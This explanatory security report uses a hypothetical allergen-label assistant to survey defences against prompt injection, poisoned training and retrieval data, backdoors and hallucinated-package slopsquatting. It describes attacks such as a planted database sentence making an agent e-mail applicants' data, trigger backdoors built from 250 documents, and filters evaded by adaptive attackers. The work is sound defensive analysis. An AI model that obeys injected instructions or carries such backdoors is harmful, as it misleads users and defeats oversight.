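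In the map-reduce design, a separate model call reads each document and returns an answer in a narrow format, such as yes or no, and ordinary code combines the answers. An instruction injected into one invoice can then make the answer about that invoice false, but it can't affect how the system reads the other invoices. Another design, context minimisation, deletes text once it is no longer needed. A car dealer's chatbot might turn a customer's message into a database query and discard the message before writing its reply, so that an injected demand for a discount has no effect on the reply.

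Willison proposed the dual-model design in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never sees outside text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an e-mail address, ordinary software stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can then send a message to VAR1 without seeing the address.

Some of these designs let the quarantined model pass short, strictly formatted answers back to the planner, but it is unclear how strict the format has to be. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could read function names from untrusted documentation if each name were limited to 30 characters. Willison (2025) comments on their paper in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* and suspects that a creative attacker could fit a harmful suggestion into a name of that length.

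### CaMeL and its successors

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that an attacker can still change the values used in a dual-model system's plan, even if the plan itself stays intact. For example, a user might ask an assistant to send Bob a document, with Bob's address to be found in some meeting notes. If an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model that reads them may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the address.

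Their own system, CaMeL, therefore tracks where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. In the label assistant, the process might run as follows:

1. The application requests a label for a changed biscuit recipe. The privileged model sees this request and the descriptions of its tools, but no supplier records.
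2. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the records, has the quarantined model list the allergens in each handling note, combines those lists with the tick-boxes and saves a draft.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A list extracted from a handling note keeps the note's tag.
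4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The manufacturer might decide that a handling note may add an allergen to a draft but never remove one that a tick-box declares.
5. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks a person.

Even a persuasive note claiming that the sesame warning is out of date would change nothing, because the check in step 4 depends on where a value came from, not what it means.

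This protection depends on accurate tracking. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found leaks in CaMeL's interpreter, which marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it. For example, a program might set a variable to "rich" and change it to "poor" if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays "rich" and gets no secret tag, even though it reveals that the balance isn't low. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language without such gaps, gave a computer-checked proof that its tracking is sound, and used it to build an agent called Randori. *CaMeLoT* (2026), another successor, checks a plan before it runs, whereas CaMeL applies its policies at each tool call.

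Protection can also fail where one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL: a coordinator, an agent that queried a database and an agent that sent messages. The coordinator pasted text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. A sentence planted in the database could therefore make the messaging agent e-mail job applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction that may not contain any tool's output and a set of values that the receiving agent's planner never sees.

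### What the designs cost in completed tasks

Most published measurements use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, or an adaptation of it. The table shows how many tasks agents completed when not under attack, before and after researchers added a protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the tests in the first four rows, and Garby and colleagues ran those in the last row.

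| Protection added | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies (fixed plan and quarantined model) | GPT-5.5, industrial equipment tasks | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.5, multi-agent AgentDojo | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-4.1, multi-agent AgentDojo | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Multi-CaMeL, on top of CaMeL | GPT-5.5, multi-agent AgentDojo | 73.2% | 66.0% |
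| Policy checks, on top of CaMeL | GPT-5.2, AgentDojo banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |

Stronger models tend to lose less performance. On the industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced performance by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Both now have successors, which may lose even less. The banking figures are rough because they come from only 16 different tasks, each run three times. Still, policy checks roughly halved the number of completed tasks with a second model as well.

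Most of the failures in Peters-Gill's tests came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that finds a reference to another file can open it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for it. In other failures, which were harder to notice, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or period returned data for a similar one, and the program that had called it carried on. If the label assistant used a similar ingredient's record in this way, the result could be dangerous.

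Policies make agents fail more tasks because many legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file, need data flows that the policies forbid. With its checks on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, about as many as CaMeL did without policies. This is partly because Randori's planner can approve an untrusted value when the task requires it, which makes the agent more useful but also weakens the protection.

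CaMeL does worse in other comparisons. In *SecureClaw* (2026), it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 30% of ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, SecureClaw, completed 61% and let few attacks through. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than filters because it has to write long programs.

The label assistant can avoid most of these drawbacks because its work follows the same steps every time. The developers can write the plan themselves, as ordinary code that fetches the records, has a model without tools read each one separately, combines the answers and saves a draft. The assistant would no longer be an agent, so it could not search again to investigate an odd record, but it could pass such records to the employee. This design seems worth that loss of flexibility for this product.

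### Filters, training and attackers who adapt

Some defences are meant to stop the model from obeying planted instructions. They include filters, training, tags around outside text, and repeating the user's request after that text. These measures are often easy to add to an existing product, but Willison objects that a filter which catches 95% of attacks would count as a failure in web security, because attackers will look for the other 5%.

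Tests that use a fixed set of attacks make many of these defences look better than they are. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an adaptive attacker, a language model that proposes a planted text, is told only whether it worked, and revises it a limited number of times. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the adapted attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks on that agent close to zero. Of these, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, also withstood the adapted attacks. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the gap between fixed and adapted attacks may be smaller on current models. Ma and colleagues also cite tests in which attackers who had full knowledge of the defence and access to the model's weights succeeded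 over 90% of the time against many published defences.

Vague requests made attacks much more likely to succeed, especially when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever a message said. The label application should therefore always name the action and take only the values from the records.

Most tests of the stricter designs have also used fixed attacks, so their near-perfect scores are weak evidence on their own. In the multi-agent AgentDojo tests, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no added defence, which suggests that the attacks were too easy. The stronger argument for these designs is that the attacker's text never reaches the planner, so rewording it doesn't help.

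Supporters of filters and training reply that no single layer has to be perfect. An attacker who must get the same text past a trained model, a classifier and a limit on tools will need more attempts, and those attempts leave traces. If two layers each missed 5% of attacks independently, together they would miss 0.25%. The real figure is probably higher, because wording that gets past one language model may well get past another.

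Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers some of the best recent evidence for layered defences. In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scans the results of tool calls for planted instructions, and a classifier checks the agent's actions before they run. The outside firm Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. A similar check in OpenAI's coding agent cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%.

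The results also depend heavily on the model. With the extra checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models, so auto mode had few left to stop. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so it doesn't show how the layers would perform against attacks adapted to them. Willison wants more independent confirmation and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

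Teams can combine the two approaches. Microsoft recommends marking untrusted text and also deciding in advance what the system must never do. For the label assistant, one such boundary could be that the model can't send anything to the printers without an employee's approval.

### False values in permitted fields

A strict design controls which actions an agent can take and which sources can influence them, but it cannot establish whether a permitted source is accurate. Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, and both failures involved the same task. The user had told the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, and the agent did so after the attacker had replaced the bill with a false one. To prevent this by tracking sources, Randori would have to stop all file contents from influencing payments, which would make the task impossible even with a genuine bill. CaMeL's evaluation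 ran into the same kind of case, which its threat model excludes.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar weakness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's approach to them and adds checks on what the screen shows. An advertisement imitating a cookie notice got past some of these checks, and a subtler change to the pixels got past even the strictest. Peters-Gill and colleagues call an attack "branch steering" when false data selects one of the actions the plan already allows.

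The label assistant's policy on handling notes would stop a supplier from removing the sesame warning that way. A supplier could still add false warnings, which would be a nuisance but much safer than missing ones. But if the supplier falsely ticked "no" for sesame, every permission check would pass, because the supplier is allowed to fill in that box.

### Why people approve too readily

Many of these designs ask a person to decide when the software can't. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, which suggests that this happens often. But most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

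Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

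The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with real code. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default. Even so, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with approval becoming a habit. When nearly every request is harmless, approving without reading is nearly always correct, and careful reading just delays the work.

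People seem to make better decisions when they are given fewer, more meaningful ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of the rejected plans were surely rejected over taste rather than safety, but the higher rate suggests that users read the plans.

The employee who approves allergen labels is in a similar position to the testers, since almost every draft is correct. Software could compare each draft with the tick-boxes and highlight any differences, so the employee knows where to look. The manufacturer could also occasionally add a deliberately wrong draft to the queue to see how often the employee catches it, provided the software stops those drafts from reaching the printers. Neither measure would catch the supplier's false "no" for sesame, because the draft would match the record.

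## Poisoned data from suppliers and public sources

The supplier's false "no" for sesame is an example of data poisoning, which means planting false or hostile material in data that a model learns from, retrieves or remembers. Unlike an injection, poisoned material need not contain an instruction, so a model that ignored every planted command would still repeat a planted falsehood. The falsehood is also harder to spot, because "contains no sesame" looks like thousands of honest entries, while an order to approve a draft looks out of place in a handling note. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives this difficulty as one advantage of false statements over injected instructions, which detectors in earlier studies had caught with few false alarms.

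Poisoning is deliberate, but a supplier who ticks the wrong box by accident creates the same false record, so checking whether the data is true can catch both. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) classifies poisoning as tampering in the STRIDE checklist. It classifies losing the record of where data came from as repudiation, because nobody can then trace a bad output to its source.

### Four places where bad data can enter

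*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, sorts threats by the stage of a system's life cycle in which they occur. This is useful for understanding poisoning, because the same false statement is much harder to remove from some places than from others.

Poisoned data can enter through pretraining, fine-tuning, the retrieval store or the memory that some agents keep between sessions. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by training on a vast collection, mostly from the public web. In fine-tuning, a developer trains that model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job.

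| Place | Who can write there | How long the effect lasts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone who can publish or edit web pages that the developer collects | Usually the life of the model, though later training may weaken it | Retrain the model or switch to another |
| Fine-tuning data | Staff, contractors, and customers or suppliers whose records become examples | Until the team replaces the fine-tuned model | Delete the bad examples and fine-tune the original model again |
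| Retrieval store | Suppliers, wiki editors, website owners and insiders | Until someone corrects or deletes the record | Correct the record, rebuild the index and recheck earlier outputs |
| Agent's memory | The agent itself, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads | Until the entry expires or someone deletes it | Delete the entry and anything the agent derived from it |

A product team controls the retrieval store and can usually repair it within a day, but it has almost no control over pretraining data and may never find out that a document in that data was false.

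### How few documents a backdoor needs

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the data. Bigger models learn from more text, so under that assumption an attacker would have to poison an unrealistic number of documents, and the largest models would be the safest.

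*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, also called weights). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred tokens of gibberish.

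With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

An attacker could probably place far more poisoned text than those 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training set. That is over a thousand times the 250 documents' share.

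This is still some way from a working attack on a commercial product. Gibberish is a crude behaviour, and a subtler one may need more documents. The largest model was small by the standards of 2026. Developers also train models further after pretraining to make them helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor survives a realistic version of this. In a smaller experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The study does establish that a developer can't make poisoned documents harmless just by collecting more data.

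An attacker who wants a model to be wrong about a subject for everyone doesn't need a trigger. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke bad answers, rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. The increase is modest, but the unchanged scores are more worrying because companies often use benchmarks to choose a model. In its account of the study, NYU Langone attributes the weakness to medical models' dependence on unverified text from the web.

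The label team can't inspect its model's pretraining data, but it can limit how much the product relies on what the model learned from it. The product may use the model's general knowledge to question a record, such as one for tahini, a sesame paste, that declares no sesame, but should never use it as a reason to leave an allergen off.

### Fine-tuning, and clean data that activates a poison

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and companies often take the examples from contractors, customers or their own past records. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. As in pretraining, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They got similar results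 when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* also reports that poisoned medical samples affected both open and proprietary models, so buying a closed model doesn't remove the risk of poisoned examples.

Adding clean data can even make poisoned data work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model fine-tuned on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned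 Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the result.

The poison in this experiment relied on subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to a copy of itself through unrelated data. Clean data also strengthened the poison in a test that didn't rely on this effect. The poisoned examples in that test paired the name Michael with obsolete 19th-century bird names. Qwen3-8B rarely adopted a 19th-century persona when trained on 600 of these examples alone. After the researchers added 20,000 clean examples that paired other users' names with current bird names, it did so in 71.9% of its answers to Michael.

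Clarke and colleagues think the cause is contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the task of listing numbers, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the name or the German trait, which leaves the name as the likelier explanation. A simple formula estimates *L*, the share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

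*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

*P* is the number of poisoned examples, *N* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after 100,000 closely matching clean ones are added. If the clean examples are unrelated (*q* = 0), the figure stays at 3%. This fits the German experiment, where replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed the effect. The close match with the observed 0% and 72% is weak support for the formula, because the constants were not measured.

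Supplier records fit this pattern closely. If the manufacturer fine-tunes a model on past labels, one supplier's name will appear in all of that supplier's records and in nobody else's, alongside thousands of similar records from honest suppliers. The name could then act as the trigger without anyone adding an odd phrase. Experiments on such records are lacking, and Clarke and colleagues used only small language models. Still, the team could easily remove supplier names before training. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising the templates and tags that reveal where each example came from, a similar precaution that they have not tested.

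These results mean a team that screens each new batch of examples separately could fine-tune a test model on one supplier's batch, find nothing wrong and still create a backdoor when it mixes that batch with the others. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

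*Follow the Gradient* (2026) proposes judging each example by how it would change the model during training, because examples that weaken a model's safety often look harmless. This may catch material that a reader would miss, but if the method scores examples one at a time, it could miss a poison that works only in combination with other data. The team should therefore test the model trained on the final mixture, using prompts that contain each supplier's name.

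### False records in the retrieval store

Training data takes months to affect a product, but a false record in a retrieval store can affect the next answer. According to Zou and colleagues, a planted text works only if the system retrieves it for the attacker's chosen question and the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. In their main setting, the attacker could not read the store, question the model or examine the retrieval software. In one dataset, they added five planted texts per targeted question to a store of 2,681,468 texts, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions.

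Five texts can be enough because a model reads only the few texts that best match the question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that the attack works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. It proposes another attack, CorruptRAG, which *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) lists among those that need only one planted text. CorruptRAG presents the false answer as newer information that corrects the old. This will be hard to filter out, because honest texts often correct older ones too, for example when a supplier changes a recipe.

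Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, give more recent figures for a single planted passage. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, endorsed the false answer to 35 of 100 questions in one dataset and 42 of 100 in another. They also designed a test in which a planted passage misleads only in combination with a genuine one. In the label assistant's shared database, for example, a planted entry might state that spice blend 7 is the same product as blend 4, and a genuine record might show that blend 4 contains no sesame. Together they imply that blend 7 contains none either. The planted entry doesn't mention sesame, so a check for false allergen claims would pass it.

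The label assistant fetches records by ingredient, whereas the systems in these experiments searched for similar text. This limits an attacker, because a supplier's record for paprika can't turn up in a search for flour. But the assistant always reads that record when a recipe contains the supplier's paprika, so a poisoned record doesn't have to outnumber genuine ones to be read.

A newer model might not help much either. One example in Zou and colleagues' paper is a question about who runs OpenAI, which a model may be able to answer from its training data, but that data won't show which production lines a spice supplier cleaned last week.

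### Filters that learn the wrong clue

Developers can put a filter between the store and the model to discard suspicious documents. Published filters often score very well, but Kumar and Sahaym found that many tests contain clues that make the attack easy to detect. The released code for PoisonedRAG puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage. A filter can learn to detect this, but an attacker could leave the question out.

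When Kumar and Sahaym removed only the question from the original planted passages, the search still retrieved 93% of them. The best of the published content filters they rebuilt missed 19% of the planted passages before the change and 76% after it. Length also helped defences detect planted passages. When Kumar and Sahaym padded false medical passages to the usual length with meaningless shuffled words, the first stage of a defence called TrustRAG went from missing none to missing 83%.

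Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations. At least eight used passages containing the question, and five others used passages whose length or repetition made them detectable. Twelve gave no false-positive rate at the setting the filter would use in practice. That rate matters to the label team because a filter that discards genuine supplier records could itself remove an allergen warning. Kumar and Sahaym report that their own filter let through 97.7% of poisoned documents from an attacker who knew how it worked.

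Dahal and Xiong found that one detector, which looks for unusual retrieval scores, caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when there was one planted passage, but none when there were five. Five planted passages can fill the set of retrieved documents, leaving few or no legitimate ones for comparison.

Defences can also cause new errors. With one planted passage, TrustRAG prevented 16 failures and caused 6, according to researchers who read the 40 replies in which it had removed or introduced the attacker's answer. Counting those replies without reading them showed no net benefit, because TrustRAG removed the answer from 20 and introduced it into 20 others. In most of the second group, however, the model mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it. Simply telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised its endorsement of false answers from 35% to 61% in one dataset,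 so a team should test any such warning before relying on it.

Some attacks are outside a filter's scope. *RAGuard* (2026), a layered defence against false passages, does not address an attacker who floods the store with irrelevant documents, because it can filter only what the search has retrieved. Kumar and Sahaym's threat model excludes fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources, which are the main case for the label assistant.

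### Memory that outlives its source

An agent with memory saves notes for later sessions, and an outsider can influence those notes by writing something the agent reads. The agent can easily leave out the source when it saves a note. For example, a supplier might write, "We believe our new line is free of sesame," and the agent could save this as "new line: sesame-free." A month later, it would read the note as an established fact, even if the supplier had since corrected the original record.

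To clean up, the team has to know where each note came from. Each note should include its source and date, and should expire unless someone confirms it. Notes that an agent derives from other notes need the same information, or deleting the original note will leave the derived notes in place.

The label assistant can avoid the problem by keeping no memory between recipes. However, the shared database poses a similar risk, because the application adds approved allergen entries to it and later looks them up. An incorrect entry could then be mistaken for confirmation from an outside source. The application should mark its own entries and never count them as a second source.

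### Downloaded models and datasets

A team that downloads an open model inherits any problems from its training and any changes made since. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers planted false biomedical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights. They checked the method on 1,025 false facts, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. A buyer who ran the usual tests would have had little reason to reject it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, a tampered model posted on Hugging Face to demonstrate the danger.

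The model file itself can also be dangerous. Many older models come in Python's pickle format, which can contain commands as well as data, so loading the file can run an attacker's code. The safetensors format holds only the weights and a description of them. Teams should prefer it, and open older formats only on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or company data. Some models also come with program files, which need the same review as any other outside software. A safe format protects the computer but doesn't make the model accurate, because a false fact in the weights would survive conversion from pickle to safetensors.

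Datasets can change after a team reviews them but before it uses them. Some large public datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. The same kind of oversight let Noma receive Salesforce data through a $5 domain. A team can guard against such changes by keeping its own copy of the version it reviewed and a checksum, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does.

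### Laboratory attacks and real ones

Suppliers falsified records long before AI. In 2013, European shops were found to be selling horse meat that labels and paperwork described as beef. A language model may replace an employee who would have noticed something odd, though it doesn't make such fraud more likely.

Security companies have also found malicious model files on Hugging Face that run hidden code when someone loads them. Some of the prompts that Microsoft collected from 31 companies tried to influence assistants' memory by telling them to remember a company as a trusted source. These prompts are injections, but their effects can last, like those of poisoned data.

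The evidence for the other attacks comes from experiments and demonstrations in which researchers planted the backdoors in pretraining and fine-tuning data, edited the medical model's weights and ran the PoisonedRAG attacks on test systems. Well-documented cases of criminals doing the same to a commercial product are hard to find. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give poisoned weights their lowest likelihood score, because the attack takes considerable resources and has no public tools, and give direct prompt injection the highest. This ranking seems broadly right for a small company's product. However, a lack of known cases is weaker evidence of rarity for backdoors than for most attacks, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears and a victim could have one for years without noticing.

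### Provenance, signatures and independent checks

A provenance record lists where a piece of data came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since. A digital signature adds a mathematical check that a particular organisation approved the file and that nobody altered it afterwards. Together they stop a stranger from posing as a supplier and an intruder from editing a dataset unnoticed. But they can't show that the data is true, because a supplier can put a valid signature on a form that wrongly says "no" for sesame.

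Provenance is more useful after a lie is discovered. If the manufacturer learns in June that a supplier has been hiding sesame since March, it has to find every label that relied on that supplier's records. Good provenance lets it do this with a database query, instead of having someone reread months of drafts while the products stay on the shelves. Signed records also make it harder for the supplier to deny having sent the false information.

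The manufacturer needs a second source to detect the lie. Alber and colleagues checked medical answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about a fifth of its alarms were false. The method suits facts that experts have already settled and written down, so it would not help the manufacturer check the state of one supplier's production line.

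The second source also has to be independent of the first. Suppose that 1 in 100 ingredients containing sesame arrives with a false "no" on its form, and that a laboratory test misses sesame 5% of the time. If the manufacturer tests everything, only 1 in 2,000 of those ingredients goes undetected. If it instead compares the form with the shared database, and the database entry came from the same supplier, both can contain the same false "no" and the figure stays at 1 in 100.

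When independent sources disagree, the label should follow the more cautious one until a person has investigated the disagreement. This will cause some unnecessary warnings, which inconvenience people with allergies but don't endanger them.

Testing every delivery would be expensive, but random tests can still catch a supplier who keeps lying. If the manufacturer tests one delivery in ten, and the test detects sesame 95% of the time, each contaminated delivery has a 9.5% chance of exposing the supplier. Over 20 such deliveries, the chance rises to about 86%, calculated with the same formula as an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts. Customers may have eaten from the earlier deliveries by then, so the first few from a new supplier are most worth testing.

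## Unvetted packages and flawed code from AI coding agents

The label assistant's developers have suppliers too, the people who publish the software packages the application needs. The team doesn't know most of them, and a coding agent can add a package from a new supplier in seconds.

### How a package gets into the product

Suppose the team wants the application to read allergen tables from the PDF certificates that ingredient suppliers send, and asks the coding agent to add this feature. The work might go as follows:

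1. The agent picks a package that reads PDFs, often by writing a name it learned in training. A developer would probably have compared a few candidates and noticed who maintained each one, how old it was and how many people used it.
2. The agent picks a version. If it names none, the installer normally takes the newest.
3. The agent runs an install command, which downloads the package from a public registry. The main ones are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Some packages contain install scripts, which may run at once with the same access to files and passwords as the developer has. Typing this command used to give the developer a last chance to look at the name.
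4. The installer also fetches the packages that this one depends on, and the packages that those depend on. One command can bring in dozens, which few developers ever inspected by hand.
5. The agent uses the package in the application and runs the tests, so the package's own code now runs as well.
6. The agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the product. The new package may appear there as one extra line in a long list.

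A review at the last step can protect the product but not the developer's machine, where a malicious package will already have run.

Developers have never been reliable at noticing malicious packages. Attackers have long registered misspellings of popular package names and waited for developers to mistype them. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) cites more than 1,200 documented attacks in six years that relied on confusing names. An AI coding agent can skip even the brief check a careful developer would make.

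### Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes generate plausible names for packages that don't exist. Usually the install command fails and the agent tries something else. But in a tactic called slopsquatting, attackers register these names first. An attacker can ask popular models thousands of programming questions, collect the invented names and publish malware under them. When someone's agent later generates one of those names, the installer downloads the malware.

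This attack works only if models produce the same false package names repeatedly, and Spracklen and colleagues found that they often do. They collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models, including GPT-4 and several small open ones, and used the code and follow-up questions to list the packages each model recommended. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist, and these included 205,474 different names. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and repeated each one ten times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never did. An attacker can therefore repeat a prompt a few times to check whether a name recurs before registering it.

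A filter for spelling mistakes would miss most of these names, because only 13.4% of the false Python names were within two characters of a real one. Another 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages, which suggests that the models had confused the two languages.

More recent measurements are lower than that overall average. In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The open model was no longer much worse than the others. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package could catch customers of several AI companies. Outsiders can't register all of these names, because the registries prohibit some and others fall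 in namespaces reserved for an organisation.

Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that about 25% of the Python packages named by eight models, some of them very small, did not exist. Giving the models retrieved information about packages cut this to 11.5%. Churilov did not test agents that look up packages before choosing them. Such agents probably invent fewer names, but a registry search can also return an attacker's package.

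### Evidence of real attacks

Two experiments with harmless packages suggest that invented package names attract downloads. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package called "huggingface-cli", a name that models kept suggesting, and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. 張 (2026) reports a similar test from January 2026 in *幽靈依賴*, a Chinese-language article on "phantom dependencies". Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security registered "react-codeshift", a name that models had apparently assembled from two real packages, and within weeks 237 software repositories had downloaded it. Download counts include automated copying and scanning, so they overstate the number of people at risk.

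Attackers seem to have registered few of these names so far. Churilov tracked 2,282 invented names for about six months, and somebody registered 25 of them, about 1%. One of these packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers also register names to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously removed malware.

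There is even less evidence of actual victims. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) gives a second-hand account, on a company blog, of a coding agent that recommended a malicious package to an engineer at the software firm Softjourn. The agent had invented the package's name, which an attacker had already registered. The engineer followed a company rule to check such suggestions by hand, saw that the project was a few days old with almost no downloads, and stopped. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes nearly 800 malicious packages that appeared on npm within 48 hours. Their names looked like typical AI inventions, but that doesn't prove that any model had produced them. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers used another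 technique, HalluSquatting, to run their own code through popular AI assistants, but this was a demonstration and not a criminal attack.

Attackers can also make models recommend a package that exists. 張 describes a campaign called PromptMink, which researchers link to a North Korean group. The attackers published packages that worked as described, wrote the documentation to make language models more likely to choose them, and hid the malware in another package that these depended on. An agent that avoided invented package names could still choose one of these packages.

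### Why checking that a package exists does not help

Checking whether a suggested package exists, as developers are often told to do, does not protect them once an attacker has registered the name. The check catches only unregistered names, which an installer would reject anyway.

The check also misses legitimate packages that do a different job from the one needed. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of AI inventions and found a package on PyPI for each. A model might suggest one of them, "tabula", to the label team for reading PDF tables, but that package formats plain-text tables and was last updated in 2012. The team needs "tabula-py". Installing "tabula" would probably just cause an error, but it would also put an unknown publisher's code in the product.

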